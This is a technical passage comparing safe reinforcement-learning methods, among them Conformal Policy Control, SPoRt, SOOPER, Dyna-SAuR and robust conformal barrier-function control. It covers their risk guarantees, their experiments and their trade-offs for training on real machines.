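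When the tolerance is low, the second term can be large. In the driving example, a rough calculation with a finer range of caps gives an ε of just under 1 per cent, which raises the guaranteed level from 1.5 to about 2.4 per cent. With ten times as many records, ε would be about a tenth as large.

The guarantee also holds in later rounds, after the agent has used several deployed policies and added the results to its records. Each record's weight must then account for all the policies that produced the data. Computing the exact weights requires summing over every order in which the records could have occurred, and ten records have 3.6 million possible orders. Prinster and colleagues therefore treat the past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, but their theorem covers only the exact weights.

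The guarantee holds on average over the possible sets of records, whereas SPoRt's certificate holds with a stated confidence. An unlucky set can therefore lead to a policy that exceeds the tolerance, but the average guarantee needs less data. For a base policy with no recorded failures, 99 records are enough for an adjusted risk of 1 per cent. A certificate for the same level needs about 300 episodes at 95 per cent confidence and about 1,600 at SPoRt's β = 10⁻⁷.

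The method also assumes that the base policy's true risk is within the tolerance and that contexts keep coming from the same distribution. The learned policy can be trained in any way, as long as neither policy rules out actions the other can take.

To draw an action, the computer can use *rejection sampling*. It draws a proposal from the learned policy and accepts it with probability:

min( 1, cap × π_base(a|x) / π_task(a|x) )

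If the computer rejects a proposal, it draws again. In the driving example with a cap of 1.2, it always accepts slow driving and accepts fast driving two times in three, so it accepts 70 per cent of proposals overall. Drawing proposals from the base policy is more efficient when the cap is small. Either way, the computer never has to calculate the scaling factor, which would be impossible for a language model because it can produce an enormous number of sequences. The deployed policy also doesn't have to be a bell curve.

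### Three experiments with high tolerances

The first experiment, on medical question answering, tests the calibration step but not policy control. It uses GPT-3.5-Turbo answers that GPT-4o had split into claims, each with a confidence score. The calibration sets the score below which a claim is removed, and the loss is the fraction of the remaining claims that are false. This loss can rise when the threshold is stricter. If two of ten claims are false and the filter removes a true one, the false fraction rises from 20 to about 22 per cent.

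Over 25 random splits of the data, the generalised method kept the average false fraction at or below each target level. It retained at least as many true claims as either alternative Prinster and colleagues tested, and often many more.

In the second experiment, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot-arm motion, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. It favoured records for which its predictions were most uncertain. An artificial constraint made many of those records infeasible, and the limit on choosing infeasible records was 20 per cent. Conformal Policy Control stayed within this limit while the prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without the limit.

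The third experiment imitates biomolecular design with artificial test functions. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32. A sequence scored well if it contained parts of four hidden patterns, and some sequences were infeasible. After each round, the model was fine-tuned on the results. The infeasible share quickly rose above 80 per cent without control, but followed the chosen tolerance when control was applied. Tolerances above 60 per cent gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer tests.

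An additional experiment on a two-dimensional optimization task used a tolerance of 40 per cent. Tolerances this high suit a search in which a failure wastes one test. They do not show how well the approximate weights work at 1 per cent, where a few records with large weights can determine the result.

### From single actions to whole episodes

In Conformal Policy Control, each round consists of a context, an action and a loss, and the action doesn't affect the distribution of later contexts. A robot's turn does affect what it sees next, so the engineer could treat a whole episode as one action. The environment's probabilities would cancel, as they do in SPoRt's proof, and each episode's weight would be the product of its action ratios.

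The sequence experiment already works this way, because a language model produces its 32 symbols one at a time. But the computer can discard a finished sequence before anyone tests it, while a robot can't undo an episode it has driven. The engineer would therefore have to limit the ratio at every step, as SPoRt does, and use the recorded episodes only to estimate the result.

This looks promising with SPoRt's numbers. At a ratio limit of 1.12 over 21 steps, neither an episode's weight nor the average squared weight can exceed 10.8. By the rule of thumb used earlier for importance weights, the base policy's 10,000 test episodes would be at least as informative about a given deployed policy as 930 episodes run with that policy.

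About 45 of the test episodes failed. If their average weight were 1, as it is for the other episodes, the adjusted risk would be 0.56 per cent. If all 45 had the maximum weight, it would be about 5 per cent. SPoRt guarantees a risk of at most 10 per cent, but at a much higher confidence level.

The engineer could make this estimate before each update without running the new policy, provided she had stored the states and actions of the test episodes. But loosening the limit quickly makes the estimate useless. At a limit of 1.5, a single episode could have a weight of about 5,000. Reusing the same test episodes would also require the multi-round weights, in an approximate form that the theorem doesn't cover. Prinster and colleagues report no experiment of this kind.

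### Handing over to a conservative policy

An engineer who can learn a reliable model of the environment has more options. One is SOOPER, the method by Wendl and colleagues introduced earlier. Its conservative policy takes over whenever the action proposed at step t fails this check:

cost so far + γᵗ × cautious estimate of the cost to come < budget

The estimate assumes that the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the conservative policy. To make the estimate cautious, the computer adds a penalty for every step where the model's prediction is uncertain.

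Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the robot has had no cost by step 5, where γᵗ is 0.95. If the cautious estimate is 0.06, the left side is 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.057, which is within the budget, so the learned policy acts. If the estimate is 0.12, the left side is 0.114, which is over the budget, so the conservative policy takes over. A long episode doesn't loosen the limit, but model errors have more time to add up, so the conservative policy probably acts more often.

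The learned policy trains inside the model. Whenever the check would fail, the simulated episode ends, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the conservative policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the hand-over only where it can do better on its own. It also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states improve the model, so the conservative policy has to take over less often.

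The safety proof requires reliable error margins, known limits on abrupt changes, environment noise that follows a bell curve, and a conservative policy that meets the budget under every model the engineer considers possible at the start. Wendl and colleagues also prove that the total reward lost relative to the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks; SPoRt has no comparable result.

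The uncertainty penalty in the proof can be very large because its formula includes γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99, and because it grows with the number of state dimensions. The practical version estimates uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree, but these networks may not have the reliable error margins that the proof assumes.

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained conservative policies under altered dynamics and then continued training under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. No other method that stayed within the budget clearly outperformed it. These results are averages over 128 episodes, so they reflect the expected cost, not the cost of the worst episode.

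SOOPER also stayed within the budget when it controlled a simulated cart and pole from camera images, and when its conservative policy came only from recorded data. The recordings contained 2 million steps, about 67 times as many as SPoRt's whole training run.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. The conservative policy came from a physics-based simulator. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training. SPoRt hasn't yet been tested with real training under a safety limit. Wendl and colleagues also ran the experiment with a conservative policy trained on data recorded from the real car, so the method doesn't need a simulator. But a measured cost within the budget doesn't by itself show that the probability of collision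 is small.

### Training a filter inside the learned model

A learned model can also be used to train the safety filter itself. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Dyna-SAuR, which starts from recorded data and a definition of which states count as failures. Like FAITH, it learns its filter, but it trains the filter only in the model, where failures do no harm.

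The model is reliable only near its training data, so the filter learns to treat uncertain regions as failures too. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in a safe and well-known region and −100 for leaving that region, which ends the simulated episode. Another reward term discourages unnecessary restrictions.

For each state, the filter's network outputs a vector u whose length is between 0 and 1. The filter allows every action a with w·a ≥ b, where w is the direction of u and b depends on its length. If the action is a single turning command between −1 and 1, b = 2|u| − 1. An output of 0.3 allows turns of −0.4 or more, and an output of 0.6 allows turns of 0.2 or more. If the proposed action isn't allowed, the robot executes the nearest one that is.

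The robot then trains for 40,000 steps with this filter. The new data improve the model and enlarge the well-known region, so the next filter can be less restrictive. The computer stores both the proposed action and the executed action. It uses the proposed action to train the learned policy, with a penalty for each correction, and the executed action to train the model.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation with ten random seeds. In the first task, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal near the end of its track. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per training run and got a higher return than the other safe methods. In the second task, a two-legged walker had to stay upright without jumping too high, and Dyna-SAuR matched the best of the other safe methods. It reduced failures at least 100-fold in both tasks, but a similar method without a filter got higher returns.

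These counts leave out the initial data, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Eisele and colleagues collected this data without safety constraints, using a stabilizing controller with added noise and a completely random action at every second step. On a dangerous machine, collecting data this way would defeat the purpose of the filter. An engineer could use existing logs instead, but only if they include varied actions, because the model can't otherwise predict what an unusual action does.

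There is no formal safety guarantee for the real environment. Safety carries over from the model only as far as the model is accurate. For the cart, Eisele and colleagues compared predicted and true next states on two grids of 6,561 states each, with 32 actions per state. Every prediction inside the well-known region had an error below 0.01. The check covers single steps in two slices of the cart's four-dimensional state space, so it supports the method for the cart but provides little evidence about the walker, which has 17 state dimensions.

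### Recalibrating when the filter changes the data

Conformal methods can measure a model's errors on real trajectories and give the filter a safety margin to cover them. However, the margin changes what the robot does, which changes the errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) shows that ignoring this circular dependence can make a safe robot unsafe.

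In their example, the state is a position x that must stay at or above 0. The model predicts a velocity of u for a command u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u, which has the opposite sign. The calibration policy always uses a small negative command, −u₀, so the machine moves away from the boundary. Starting positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With u₀ = 0.1, trajectories that last one unit of time and a target of 90 per cent, the calibrated error margin is about 0.31.

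With this margin, the filter requires the model's predicted velocity at the boundary to be at least 0.31, so it issues a command u of at least 0.31. The true velocity is then −0.31 or lower, and the machine crosses the boundary. The model's error there is at least 0.62, twice the calibrated margin. The calibration was correct for the old policy, but the new policy uses larger commands in the opposite direction.

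Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrate after every update with trajectories from the current policy. They also limit how much the next update can increase the model error, and call this limit a *distribution shift budget*. The next margin has to cover the measured error plus the permitted increase. The engineer finds the budget by analysing how sensitive the machine's trajectories are to a change in the margin. Because the new margin affects the size of the shift, one version of the method solves an equation in which the margin appears on both sides.

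This method gives a guarantee on the probability that a whole trajectory stays safe, and the guarantee carries over from one update to the next. SPoRt also transfers a guarantee from a tested policy to an untested one, but it does so by limiting the change in action probabilities. Because this method limits the change in model error instead, it works with deterministic controllers, for which any change would make SPoRt's probability ratio infinite. The machine's dynamics must be deterministic, so that only the starting state is random. The engineer also needs an approximate model and a *control barrier function*, a formula that is positive inside the safe region and that the filter uses to set its limits.

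Each calibration needs new trajectories, and even the basic conformal formula requires at least 99 for a 1 per cent violation probability. A training run as long as SPoRt's would then allow only 22 updates instead of 234. The method also updates a filter's margin and doesn't optimise a task reward. If a learned policy supplied the commands that the filter corrects, the budget would also have to cover changes to that policy.

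### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods for an engineer who wants to train on the real machine.

| Method | Knowledge needed | Unit of the guarantee | Effect of long episodes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPoRt (Cloete and colleagues) | a tested base policy | violation probability of one episode, with stated confidence | the bound grows exponentially | 10,000 test episodes and little room for improvement |
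| Conformal Policy Control (Prinster and colleagues) | a base policy of acceptable risk, with recorded losses and action probabilities | expected loss of one action, averaged over possible records | weights multiply at every step; untested on a robot | rejected proposals and a new calibration for each policy |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | a conservative policy, a model with reliable error margins and limits on abrupt changes | expected cost of an episode, for all training episodes at once | the budget stays the same, but the hand-over probably comes sooner | learning a model and planning in it |
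| Dyna-SAuR (Eisele and colleagues) | a definition of failure and 30,000 to 4 million varied steps | none for the real environment | model errors accumulate, so simulated episodes may have to stop early | 8 to 24 hours on a graphics processor per training run |
| Robust conformal control (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | an approximate model, a barrier function and a sensitivity analysis | probability that one trajectory stays safe | small changes have longer to grow, so the margin may have to increase | new calibration trajectories for every update |
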